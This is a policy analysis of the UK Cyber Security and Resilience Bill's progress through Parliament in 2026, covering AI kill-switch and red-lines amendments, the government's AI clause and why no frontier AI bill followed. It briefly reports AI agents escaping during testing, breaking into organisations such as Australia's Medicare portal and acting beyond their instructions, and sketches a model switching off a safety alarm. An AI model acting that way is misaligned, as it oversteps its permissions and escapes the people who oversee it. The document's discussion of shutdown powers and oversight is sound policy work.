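Regulations from 2018 require operators of essential services, including energy, transport, health care and drinking water, to manage the risks to their computer systems and report serious incidents. Some online businesses, such as search engines and cloud companies, have similar duties. The bill adds data centres, "managed service providers" (companies that run other organisations' IT) and "critical suppliers", according to MLex's *UK cyber bill document sets out proposed changes to NIS framework* (2026). A critical supplier is a company whose failure could disrupt an essential service, and the rules cover it only if a regulator designates it. The rules apply to companies that provide the relevant services in the UK, wherever they are headquartered, according to Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*.

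Ministers did not write the bill with AI developers in mind, and it was unclear whether the bill covered them. Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones therefore tabled an amendment to find out whether the online services in the bill included large language models and AI agents.

### Attempts in the Commons

The bill began in the Commons in November 2025. In January 2026 the campaign group PauseAI submitted evidence on the risks of "autonomous and adaptive systems" in high-stakes settings (PauseAI UK, 2026). On 5 February Ben Spencer, a Conservative technology spokesman, moved an amendment with similar wording. It would have required operators reporting an incident to say whether an autonomous or adaptive system had failed in a way new to their sector, even if someone had prevented the damage (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026).

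Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, thought the bill already dealt with AI. He told the same committee that managed service providers would have to keep up with the tools attackers might use, including AI, and defend themselves accordingly (Parallel Parliament, 2026). That requirement covers criminals who attack a company with AI, but less clearly covers Spencer's concern, a company's own AI agent going wrong.

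Alex Sobel's amendment went much further. It would have let ministers take "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or the AI systems running in them, in an emergency. Sobel's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) lists eleven supporters: seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives, Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru and the independent Iqbal Mohamed. One of the Conservatives, George Freeman, is a former science minister.

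MPs finished with the bill on 16 June without adding Sobel's clause. Much of the interest that day was in foreign technology. The new clauses for debate included one for a review of risks from suppliers that foreign states own or control, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that MPs rejected a proposal for a strategy on reliance on foreign technology by 255 votes to 77. In July, MLex's *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn* reported that senior parliamentarians thought the bill still failed to deal with AI effectively.

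### The peers' kill switch

The Lords committee stage opened on 1 September, after a summer of news about escaped AI agents. By then peers had tabled several amendments on AI, listed in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026).

| Amendment | Sponsors | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Last-resort powers | Clement-Jones, Kidron, Harding | Ministers could order the shutdown of data centres or widely used AI systems |
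| Red lines | Kidron, Clement-Jones, Harding | AISI would have to approve certain AI products before anyone offered them in the UK |
| Powers for AISI | Clement-Jones | AISI could set standards for some frontier systems, inspect them and suspend their use |
| Near misses | Harding | Regulated companies would report cyber threats and narrowly avoided incidents within 72 hours |

Clement-Jones, Kidron and Baroness Harding form a combination that can win votes in the Lords. Clement-Jones is a Liberal Democrat, Kidron is a crossbencher, and Harding is a Conservative who ran the telecoms company TalkTalk when hackers stole its customers' data in 2015.

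The press concentrated on the first amendment. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*, reported on 3 September that peers considered it a "vital safety net". The amendment was Sobel's clause with some changes. The peers added a subsection on penalties without renumbering all the cross-references after it, so some point to the wrong place.

Under the peers' version, a minister could order a shutdown only with reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to the compromise of an important computer system, and that this had created a catastrophic risk. The definition includes large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, and severe, large-scale harm to human life. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days, and the company could go to the High Court, which could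 cancel the order or award compensation.

The preparations might have mattered more than the switch. Data centres and AI providers would have had to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, keep a secure line to the government and rehearse the procedure. Anyone who failed to do so could have gone to prison for up to two years. But all of this depended on regulations that ministers "may" make, so a government that disliked the idea could have chosen not to make them.

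A British minister can cut the power to a data centre in Slough far more easily than to one in Texas. The peers tried to address this by covering any AI system with a substantial number of British users, but shutting down a system hosted abroad would still have depended on a foreign company obeying the order. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reported a different criticism, that British firms also needed to depend less on foreign technology. A country whose hospitals run on a foreign model would be reluctant to switch it off.

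The red lines amendment was closer to a full frontier AI law than the kill switch was. A developer would have had to show that its product could not, for example, evade human oversight, copy itself or substantially speed up sophisticated attacks on infrastructure. Given what AISI had found about Mythos's hacking skills, the leading models might well have failed this test. Because the sponsors had to keep within the subject of a cyber security bill, their red line on chemical and biological weapons applies to help with weapons "to facilitate attacks on critical infrastructure", wording that poorly describes the danger of a man-made pandemic.

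Peers do not vote in Grand Committee, the form of committee stage used for this bill, and one objection can stop an amendment. Sponsors normally use this stage to get an answer from the minister, then decide whether to force a vote at report stage.

### The October security measures

Narayan's statement for the government on 7 September relied on better security practice and new funding. The next day, the government rejected Sobel's Superintelligence Bill but did not rule out a narrower measure.

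On 12 October Narayan set out a larger package in a speech at Imperial College London and in a written statement. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) told MPs that the government could not leave it to AI developers alone to judge and control the dangers of their own systems. Baroness Twycross, who had spoken for Labour in the debate on Lord Holmes's bill, made the same statement in the Lords.

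Most of the package needed no legislation. Two pilot schemes had used frontier AI to find and fix 1,352 weaknesses in the software of 18 government departments, and ministers would extend this work. Officials would plan how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm. The government would also look at whether British expertise in computer hardware could help inspectors check developers' claims about their systems.

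Narayan also announced that AISI was again testing the newest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026), the Trump administration had been stopping testing bodies outside the United States from getting access to such models. Ministers had spent several weeks negotiating, partly at a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. The US restrictions could have prevented even a willing company from cooperating, whereas campaigners had mostly worried that a company might refuse. A British law requiring access to the model would then have forced the company to disobey one of the two governments.

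Narayan said only that ministers were "considering" how to strengthen the Cyber Bill against AI-enabled attacks and loss of control. His three examples were finding and reporting near misses, reducing AI-driven risk across organisations, and learning from AI incidents. The amendment was tabled a week later.

### What the clause would do

Ministers and their critics described the amendment very differently. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, its official purpose is to help the government understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent a repeat. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a hostile article on the website UnHerd, calls it a power to regulate AI companies anywhere in the world.

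According to Smith, the government would have very broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their systems and make developers run their own tests. It could impose sanctions on those that did not comply. The law would cover a developer as a critical supplier because an energy company or data centre used its model or a product built on it.

Both descriptions could be accurate. Ministers may want the powers mainly to investigate incidents, but a clause has to be judged by what it would let any future minister do. How far the powers go will depend on secondary legislation, the detailed regulations that ministers make under an Act. Telecompaper reports that the government will consult industry before making them. Until the regulations are in place, no developer has a new duty, and nobody outside government can say which companies will have one.

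### A power company with an American model

Suppose a British electricity company uses an American AI model to spot faults on its network and send out repair crews. While clearing a backlog of warnings, the model switches off an alarm it should have left on, and an engineer notices just in time.

The electricity company already has a duty to manage the risks to its systems, including those from AI. The Cyber Bill would also require it to make a first report of a serious incident within 24 hours. Harding's amendment would have settled questions such as whether this near miss counts as a serious incident, and Narayan has promised to look at them.

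The American developer is harder to reach. If the electricity company buys the model directly, its regulator could consider designating the developer as a critical supplier. But many companies buy AI inside a product from another firm, which pays the developer for access. In UK Parliament's *Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee*, Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative, and Clement-Jones proposed to cover goods and services supplied "through one or more intermediaries". They said regulators needed to look beyond immediate contractual suppliers, which implies that the unamended bill might have missed the developer in such a case. Smith reads the AI clause as one that would cover the developer of the underlying model too.

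If so, officials could test the model, inspect the developer and order it to investigate why the model switched off the alarm. A large developer with many British customers would probably cooperate, but one with few might ignore the order, and a fine is hard to collect from a company with no staff or assets in Britain.

Amendments the government had tabled by late August would give it a second way to put pressure on the developer. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) sets out "vendor-related directions", which would let a minister order an operator to stop using, remove or disable a supplier's product if its use could threaten national security. The supplier can be based anywhere, because the order goes to the British customer. Parliament would first have to approve regulations listing who could receive such orders, although ministers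 could act at once in an emergency and seek approval within 28 days.

| Who | What the government could require | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The electricity company | Manage the risk and report serious incidents | It may not understand why the model failed |
| The American developer, under the AI clause | Allow inspection and testing, or run its own tests | Hard to enforce abroad, and the details await regulations |
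| The electricity company, under a vendor-related direction | Stop using the model or disable it | Protects that customer and nobody else |

Vendor-related directions are not specific to AI, and ministers probably also had telecoms equipment and other foreign hardware in mind. The directions would still give ministers something like a kill switch at the customer's end. It would be slower than the peers' version and would leave the model running for everyone else, but it would not need a foreign company to obey.

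### What a frontier AI law would add

Whether the AI clause applies to a developer depends on the danger to essential services, not on the model itself, as it would under a frontier AI law. On Smith's description, a laboratory would not become a critical supplier by training a model with alarming abilities and using it internally for months without ever selling it to a power company. The summer's escapes happened during testing and development, so the clause might not have applied unless the developers already supplied an essential service and regulators had designated them as critical suppliers.

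The Cyber Bill is also about computer security, and a model that gave a terrorist good advice on growing a pathogen would be very dangerous without compromising any network. The bill is the wrong place to deal with that danger, as the peers' strained wording on weapons shows.

Developers would not need permission to release a model, and not all of them would have to produce evidence of safety beforehand. AISI would not become a statutory body with its own right of access. If the regulations are strong, the clause could partly fill the gaps the business committee identified on access, testing and incident reporting, but it does little for whistleblowers or people seeking compensation. Smith points out that a product built on an open-weight model could bring the model's developer within the law, but by then it would be too late to stop the release.

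This clause could bind some of the "handful of companies" that Labour's manifesto promised to regulate, but only in some of their dealings and only once ministers have written the rules.

### Too broad or too narrow?

Smith objects first to how ministers introduced the clause. They did so at the last stage at which peers could make substantial changes, and she expected Monday 26 October to be the only real chance to examine it. The word "quietly" is a little unfair, since Narayan had announced a week earlier that he wanted to strengthen the bill. But he had talked about near misses and lessons learned, and nobody reading his statement would have expected a power to inspect AI companies abroad.

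The clause also came too late for the most careful part of the process. MPs had finished their committee stage in February, and peers had finished theirs too. The Lords committees on the constitution and on delegated powers had reported in July, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The Constitution Committee wanted companies to be able to appeal to a tribunal against penalties for disobeying national security directions, and the delegated powers committee objected to ministers using regulations to change how much scrutiny their own codes of practice receive. The AI clause deserved at least as much attention as these provisions because it contained wide powers over another industry.

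Smith also objects that inspections could make developers slower to release models in Britain. The country depends on American and Chinese models, she argues, and developers already delay some releases there because of regulation. She says defenders need the best models as much as attackers do, and that delays could leave British companies with weaknesses they have no good way to find. Her example is a flaw in PHP, a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites, that someone had just found with OpenAI's tools.

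This is a serious drawback, though the clause might keep it relatively small. A developer can release a model to the public without supplying it to a power station, and the regulations could limit testing to models that control something important. Smith would be right if ministers designated every developer whose chatbot an energy company's staff used to write emails.

Others wanted more. Richard Wainwright of Okta, which sells identity and login software, called for the government to consider kill switches in the bill, saying that everyone wanted a "big red button" for rogue agents. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks opposed heavy-handed regulation but doubted that incident reporting would work by itself. Muncaster quotes her example of an OpenAI agent that got into Australia's Medicare portal and took months to come to light. A 24-hour reporting deadline is not much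 use if nobody notices the incident for that long. She wanted companies to monitor their agents in real time.

Both spoke after Narayan's announcement and before the amendment appeared. Baker said its success would depend on which organisations it covers, what counts as "frontier" and how it defines an incident. That list is still a good guide to what the regulations need to settle.

Narayan responded to worries about haste by saying that ministers would consider proposals with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry them out. To those who wanted a broader law, he described the October measures as "just the first steps on a longer journey". He gave no date for the next step and did not say that it would be legislation.

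### The vote on 24 November

MPs considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November. They rejected a proposed change to Lords Amendment 33, listed as Amendment (a), by 278 votes to 93, according to Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems)* (2026), although the site's party figures and list of names give 92 in favour.

| Party | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
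| Labour | 0 | 275 |
| Conservative | 86 | 0 |
| Independent | 3 | 2 |
| Democratic Unionist Party | 2 | 0 |
| Traditional Unionist Voice | 1 | 0 |
| Ulster Unionist Party | 0 | 1 |

Ayes and Noes identifies the amendment only by its number, so this vote may not have been on the AI clause, and it is not good evidence that 275 Labour MPs opposed stronger rules on AI. The pattern looks like an ordinary contest between the government and the Conservatives. No Liberal Democrat, SNP, Green or Plaid Cymru MP took part, although the SNP, the Greens and Plaid Cymru are among the keenest supporters of ControlAI's campaign.

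The bill was still going through Parliament on 28 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). It needs the King's formal assent once the two Houses have agreed the text, and the regulations will take longer. Ministers proposed the AI clause and have a large Commons majority, so the clause is unlikely to be defeated at this point.

### Why ministers moved

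The incidents probably did most to change the government's mind. Ministers had received proposals on AI since the start of the year but let the bill leave the Commons in June without accepting them. Narayan had known the arguments in February, but he had no victims to cite until AI agents broke into real organisations between July and September. In October he justified his plans by referring to agents that act beyond their instructions.

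But the incidents alone do not explain the amendment, because the government first responded to them in September with guidance and money. The peers gave ministers a reason to use this bill and a deadline for doing so. Kidron had defeated the government five times over copyright in 2025, and she now had Conservative and Liberal Democrat allies on a subject that was in the news every week. Ministers had good reason to bring an offer to report stage. They seem to have done this on at least one other subject. The same October package limited which countries could receive information under the bill, a problem on which Lord Alton, Lord Hunt and two other peers had tabled an amendment in the summer.

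The content also suggests a link to earlier proposals. Narayan's interest in near misses matches Harding's amendment and Spencer's earlier one. The powers to inspect and test resemble those Clement-Jones wanted for AISI, which he had also tied to the security of essential services. These similarities don't prove copying, since anyone trying to fit AI into a cyber security bill would propose something similar.

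Ministers' own plans also explain some of it. They had tabled the vendor-related directions by 26 August, before the Lords committee met, so they already wanted to control risks from foreign suppliers. Extending that approach to AI was a smaller change than writing a frontier AI bill. Burnham's arrival in July may have helped, because he put AI policy in the Cabinet Office under a minister who attended cabinet, but Narayan had also held the AI brief under Starmer.

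The peers did not get the measures that the government would have found hardest to accept. Neither Narayan's statement nor Smith's account of the clause mentions a kill switch, and AISI still has no power to approve models before release.

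## What the attempts have in common, and why no frontier AI bill came

Andy Burnham's government had still not announced a frontier AI bill by early December 2026. On 30 November, Burnham told MPs that people must keep control of AI. The same day, the Prime Minister's Office said he would chair a new cabinet committee on AI, pass the Cyber Bill and seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety through the G20. Burnham will host the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, though *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) suggests his timetable could change dramatically. *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (Khan, 2026) objected that "principles are not laws" and said the government had refused a few weeks earlier to commit to an AI bill or an AI regulator.

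| Attempt | Demand | Backing | What it could compel | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lord Holmes's bill, 2023 and 2025 | An AI Authority and duties on businesses that use AI | Conservative sponsor; support from most groups in the Lords | Data records and audits | First version passed the Lords, then fell; second never debated |
| Baroness Kidron's data bill amendments, 2025 | Disclosure of copyrighted training material | Crossbench sponsor; majorities in the Lords | Disclosure by developers | MPs removed them |
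| ControlAI statement, from 2024 | Binding rules for the most powerful systems | Most parties, but not Reform UK or the Democratic Unionists | Nothing | No bill |
| Debates, 2025–26 | From safety rules to a moratorium | Opened by Labour, Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent members | A minister's reply | No new law |
| Shutdown amendments to the Cyber Bill, 2026 | Emergency powers over AI systems | Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat, crossbench and others | Shutdown of data centres or AI systems | Ministers tabled the narrower AI clause |
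| Superintelligence Bill and letter, 2026 | A ban | Labour sponsor; letter from members of several parties | Inspections, suspensions and prison terms, in ControlAI's draft | Government refused |
| Select committee reports, 2026 | A general AI bill, or powers to close ten gaps | Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and one crossbencher | A government response | No commitment to a bill |

Most of the proposals with legal force, including Holmes's bill, Kidron's May 2025 amendment and the peers' shutdown power, depended on regulations that only ministers could make. A reluctant government could have delayed many of the new duties for years.

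Three governments did not introduce a frontier AI bill, probably because it was never a high enough priority for them to accept a dispute with AI companies, the Americans or the creative industries. Rishi Sunak's ministers said it was too early to legislate. Under Labour the explanation kept changing, from aligning with Washington to settling copyright to relying on existing regulators. If one obstacle had been holding up a bill that ministers badly wanted, the bill should have moved once that obstacle eased.

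### A majority that could have passed a bill

Backbenchers could not pass a law themselves because the government controls Commons time. Alex Sobel's Superintelligence Bill had to wait behind other private members' bills on a Friday, and MPs could remove Kidron's amendments each time peers restored them.

Opposition in Parliament does not explain why ministers introduced no bill. Labour's majority would have made a government bill easier to pass, and the bill Labour had in mind was short and would have affected only a few companies. The Liberal Democrats wanted stricter rules than Labour did, and the Lords had already passed Holmes's much broader bill without a vote.

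In his LabourList article, Sobel blamed "competing priorities" for the delay, and a new government with a long programme might reasonably have postponed a frontier bill for a year. That excuse was weaker by May 2026, when the King's Speech included 37 bills. Supporters of legislation responded by attaching their proposals to bills that already had parliamentary time. This got them the AI clause, but only in a form that fitted a bill about cyber security.

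### American pressure

British ministers had good reasons to avoid annoying Washington in 2025. Britain agreed a trade deal with the United States that May and a technology partnership in September. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes British policy as less cautious than the EU's but more willing to address risks than America's. A frontier AI law would have moved Britain further from the American position just as Donald Trump returned to office.

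The best evidence for this explanation is the Guardian's report in February 2025 that ministers were delaying the bill to align with the new US administration. TechRepublic reported that by December, campaigners were arguing that American resistance was quietly shaping British policy. ControlAI wanted Keir Starmer to show some independence. It is not publicly known whether American negotiators ever asked Britain to drop the bill.

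American pressure under Trump may have reinforced the delay in legislating, but the delay began before he was elected. Sunak declined to legislate while Joe Biden was president, and Biden's own executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report safety test results to the American government. In October 2024, before Trump won the election, Labour promised a consultation "shortly". Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, repeated the promise of a law the day after the election and again two weeks after Trump's inauguration.

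Ministers have also been willing to confront American technology companies on other subjects. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October 2026, Narayan (2026) said he was proud to have stood up to "the richest man in the world", an apparent reference to Elon Musk. He also took credit for announcing a social media ban for under-16s. The largest platforms it would affect are American.

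Frontier AI could be a more sensitive subject because Trump sees it as a contest with China. The White House reportedly warned G20 members to take a "hands off" approach to new global rules (Stan, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*). Three weeks after Stan's article, Burnham's government still tabled the AI clause, which could give ministers some powers over American developers. The warning may have encouraged them to keep those powers narrow.

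### Growth and lobbying

Unlike American pressure, the hope that AI would make Britain richer influenced all three governments. Sunak's white paper promised a "pro-innovation approach" in its title. Labour put its pledge of binding regulation in the manifesto chapter on growth. In December 2025 officials said that Britain already regulated AI and must avoid hindering innovation, TechRepublic reported. By May 2026 Labour's legislative programme proposed trials with relaxed rules for AI companies and no new duties for frontier developers.

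Companies had many chances to reinforce that view, since ministers met them about AI far more often than they met campaigners. The meeting records list who met ministers, but not what anyone said. Some of the meetings were probably about data centres, public contracts or copyright, and a company that discussed frontier regulation might have supported it. The records also begin in October 2024, three months after Sunak left office, so they cannot explain his decision. ControlAI had fewer meetings, but TechRepublic names Jaan Tallinn, a wealthy co-founder of Skype, as one of its backers.

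People also move between government and the companies. In September 2026 Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, complained that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic. Clifford intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public body that funds ambitious research, much of it involving AI. In a letter published by the House of Commons, Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest". The appointment came too late to explain why Labour dropped its bill, but it shows how close some of these relationships are.

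The lobbying explanation is also less straightforward now that some companies want regulation. Lehane (2026) said on 9 September, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, that OpenAI would press the US Congress for mandatory safety rules based on what models can do. OpenAI may prefer one American law to separate laws elsewhere, so this does not endorse a British bill. But ministers can no longer assume that every large developer would oppose legal duties in principle. According to Byrne's transcript, Burnham told MPs that even people in the laboratories were becoming worried about the lack of guardrails.

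Supporters of a law reply that regulation would help growth by making people trust AI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also thinks Britain could earn money by exporting AI assurance.

Ministers accept much of this. In May, Narayan told MPs that the government was developing an assurance sector, according to Westminster Brief. In September he told Parliament that seizing the opportunity required "confidence in and understanding of the technology itself". But ministers have tried to build the sector without requiring frontier developers to use it. A legal duty to have models independently checked would give British assurance companies some very large customers, but it would also raise developers' costs.

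### Waiting for copyright

Copyright is a better explanation for the delays of 2025 than for what happened before or after. The frontier bill was already late by June, when ministers reportedly decided to add copyright to it. In November they were still waiting for talks between AI companies and rights holders.

Kidron's revolt over copyright, the most effective parliamentary revolt over AI, may have helped to delay the law on frontier safety. The Guardian reported the June plan just as she was inflicting her last defeats on the government. Her success may have persuaded ministers that no AI bill could get through the Lords without a settlement on copyright.

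By spring 2026, copyright was a weaker excuse for not introducing a frontier AI bill. The Data (Use and Access) Act required ministers to publish a report on copyright and AI by that March. They did not announce a frontier bill in the King's Speech two months later, though they could have done so even if they planned to settle copyright separately.

A law requiring companies to submit models for safety tests would not have to settle whether novelists should be paid. Lord Clement-Jones thought waiting was a mistake even for rights holders, and AI companies had little reason to compromise without a deadline.

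### Would models stop coming to Britain?

Most frontier developers are based abroad, so ministers might fear that a British law would lead a company to delay its products or stop cooperating with AISI. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, has measured how often delays have happened.

GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. The researchers recorded when each model reached Britain and the EU compared with the United States, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any delay or failure to release.

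| | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|
| All releases delayed or withheld | 7% | 11% |
| Meta's releases delayed or withheld | About 15% | About 26% |
| Longest wait for the top-ranked model | None | 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus |
| Public releases delayed or withheld, January to May 2026 | None | None |

About 26 of the 375 releases over eight years, or 7 per cent, were delayed, and Britain never had to wait for the model then ranked most capable. Delays also became less common. GovAI thinks this may be because companies became better at complying with the law and keener to sell widely, while regulators clarified how existing rules applied.

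GovAI tentatively considers regulation the main cause of 56 of the 68 delays across Britain and the EU. Nine others appear to have had a different cause, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages. The main regulatory obstacle was data protection law, especially its restrictions on training models with personal data. Products that handle images, sound or live video had more difficulty than those that handle text.

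In her UnHerd article against the AI clause, Smith uses the 7 per cent figure to show that regulation is already slowing Britain's access. She is right, but the figure is weak evidence of how a frontier safety law would affect access. Britain and the EU have similar data protection law, yet the EU had more delays, which GovAI attributes to stricter enforcement and slower guidance there. This suggests that a regulator could reduce delays by explaining any new safety rules early.

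GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed models either. This is not very reassuring yet, because the Act's duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025 and became enforceable a year later, after the period covered by the study's data. The EU's experience from now on will be a much better test.

US restrictions may be a bigger danger to British access to frontier models. GovAI notes that US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw both Fable, a widely available model, and the version of Mythos that it had shared with selected organisations. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes developers increasingly limiting releases on security grounds. Britain had no frontier AI law at the time, so avoiding legislation did not guarantee access.

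AISI depends on the goodwill of AI companies, which gives ministers a more immediate reason for caution. They would have taken a risk by announcing penalties for the companies during the autumn 2026 talks over access to their newest models. But some developers had withheld models from AISI as early as 2024, when Sunak was relying on voluntary promises, and Labour originally proposed to solve this by making access compulsory.

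The business committee's answer is to leave enforcement to a separate body. Supporters can also point out that Britain already regulates foreign social media companies, and that Labour made its promise knowing that most frontier developers were foreign. The companies' location made a law harder to design and enforce, but that was already true before the election.

### Agreement on a law, but not which law

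During one week in September 2026, ministers received several different proposals on frontier AI. On 7 September, speakers at an event in Parliament called for licences for advanced AI, safeguards in the Cyber Bill and a legal basis for AISI (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say*). By 14 September, ControlAI's draft ban, Darren Jones's call for a treaty and the Joint Committee on Human Rights' plan for a general AI bill had also appeared.

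Sobel introduced the ban, chairs the human rights committee, and had proposed the shutdown power in March. A person could consistently support all three efforts, but a minister who disliked one could point to another that seemed more reasonable. The government did something similar when it rejected Sobel's ban and said it was exploring narrower measures.

These disagreements help explain why members never united behind a single text, but they do not excuse ministers, whose job was to choose one. Labour already had an outline in 2024 and could have used the promised consultation to test it. The party had also made its manifesto pledge before ControlAI first briefed a parliamentarian.

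Supporters' headline demands differ, but Labour's original plan, Clement-Jones's amendment on AISI, ControlAI's draft and the business committee's report all include some power to make companies open their models to official testing. A short bill could have created that power and left the argument about superintelligence for later. It would have disappointed people who think testing alone cannot make superintelligence safe, but they could still have voted for it.

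Several advocates of legislation now have regular access to the prime minister. Sobel, Onwurah and Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, were present when Burnham gave evidence on 30 November, according to the Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026). If the three committee chairs agreed on a minimum bill, Burnham would find it harder to treat their demands as a choice between a ban and nothing.

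### Popular, but not urgent

Ministers could ignore ControlAI's statement with little political risk. Signing it did not commit anyone to vote against the government, and far too few Labour MPs had signed to threaten its majority.

The YouGov and Ada Lovelace Institute surveys both suggest that the public favours regulation. YouGov's result deserves some caution because a campaign group helped run the poll, and because few people would say that a company should release a product without showing it is safe.

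Neither survey measures salience, meaning how much people care about AI compared with other issues, such as hospitals or the cost of living. A voter can strongly agree with a poll statement about AI and still choose a party for other reasons.

Letters to MPs roughly indicate how many people feel strongly enough to act. If all the emails that ControlAI's subscribers had sent by May 2026 went to MPs, that would be about 15 per constituency, and some subscribers probably wrote more than once. An MP would notice that many emails but have little reason to fear losing their seat over them.

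Public attention rose sharply that September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post had 175 million views, according to Stan's article on Narayan. Those views came from around the world, so they are not evidence of how British people will vote. Still, Narayan had to respond, and he said people should take worried laboratory staff seriously.

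Low salience helps explain why Starmer's government could break its promise without much trouble, but not why Burnham's government acted in October 2026, when an election was still years away. The hacking incidents and the need to get the Cyber Bill through the Lords seem to have mattered more than public opinion.

ControlAI's supporters would say that signing the statement was meant to be a first step. Sobel, Kidron and Clement-Jones all signed it and later proposed amendments that could have bound AI companies. Sixteen months of collecting signatures did not force ministers to introduce a bill, but it helped identify members prepared to do more.

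### "A bill for the sake of doing a bill"

At Labour's conference in September 2026, Narayan argued against new legislation on the grounds that Britain had, in effect, already banned superintelligence. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports his two reasons: Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build such a system, and copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

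The lawyers Breese quotes disagree with Narayan's account of the law. John Buyers of CMS said Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer can lawfully train a model on material it owns or has a licence to use. Training on other people's work without permission may infringe their copyright but is unlikely to be a crime. The copyright owners would normally have to sue for compensation or a court order to stop the training.

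Gregor Schmid of Taylor Wessing pointed to Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the closest the British courts have come to deciding whether training an AI model on copyrighted work is illegal. Getty originally claimed that Stability had infringed its copyright by training an image generator on its pictures. By the trial, Getty accepted that there was no evidence the training had happened in Britain, so it dropped that part of its claim. The case therefore did not establish that training a frontier model in Britain is illegal.

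Even if Narayan were right about training, copyright would be a poor substitute for a safety law. A company that bought enough licences could still build a dangerous model. Copyright also gives AISI no power to inspect a model trained in America and sold in Britain. The shortage of data centres may not last. Only weeks earlier, Narayan had told Parliament that Britain should be a country that "develops, deploys, and benefits from the most advanced AI".

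Narayan made a better case in his Imperial College speech. He compared the present with the Industrial Revolution, when Parliament passed laws to protect children in factories but the state could not enforce them. The government created a factory inspectorate in 1833, with only four inspectors at first. In his view, Britain again needs institutions with enough expertise to act. AISI now has more than a hundred technical experts. He also promised to "legislate wherever necessary" without looking "to law alone".

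Supporters of a frontier bill can accept all of that, since a law requiring safety tests would achieve little if nobody in government understood the results. But the Act that created the factory inspectors also let them enter mills and enforce the rules, whereas AISI cannot enter a laboratory or insist on seeing a model. His example supports building expertise and passing a law at the same time.

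Ministers have also long argued that existing regulators should deal with AI where people use it. This works well for many products, since a medical regulator knows more about hospitals than a general AI regulator would. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, replies that some problems are easier to fix once, when a developer designs the model. For example, the law could require frontier companies to make their models resist jailbreaking (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). Otherwise, several regulators might impose different rules on businesses that cannot change the underlying model.

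Narayan's preference for state capability explains much of what Burnham's government has done. In an interview with Fortune, he said that testing was "good but clearly insufficient" and that countries had to strengthen their defences. In October he said it was "likely, if not inevitable" that Britain would suffer a major cyber attack like one on Australia's health system (Woollacott, 2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). On 27 November attackers hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. Burnham said they had used AI tools. There was no evidence at that point that they had taken personal data.

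He responded by ordering an investigation and a review of every department's cyber defences. The Budget had already provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. These measures could make attacks by criminals or runaway AI agents less damaging, but they do not require developers to prevent their models from being used in such attacks.

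This approach cannot explain why Labour promised a law. In 2024, AISI already existed and regulators were already responsible for the uses of AI, yet Labour still said that the developers of the most powerful models needed binding rules. Ministers have since accepted that the risks have grown, but have not explained why the case for those rules is weaker.
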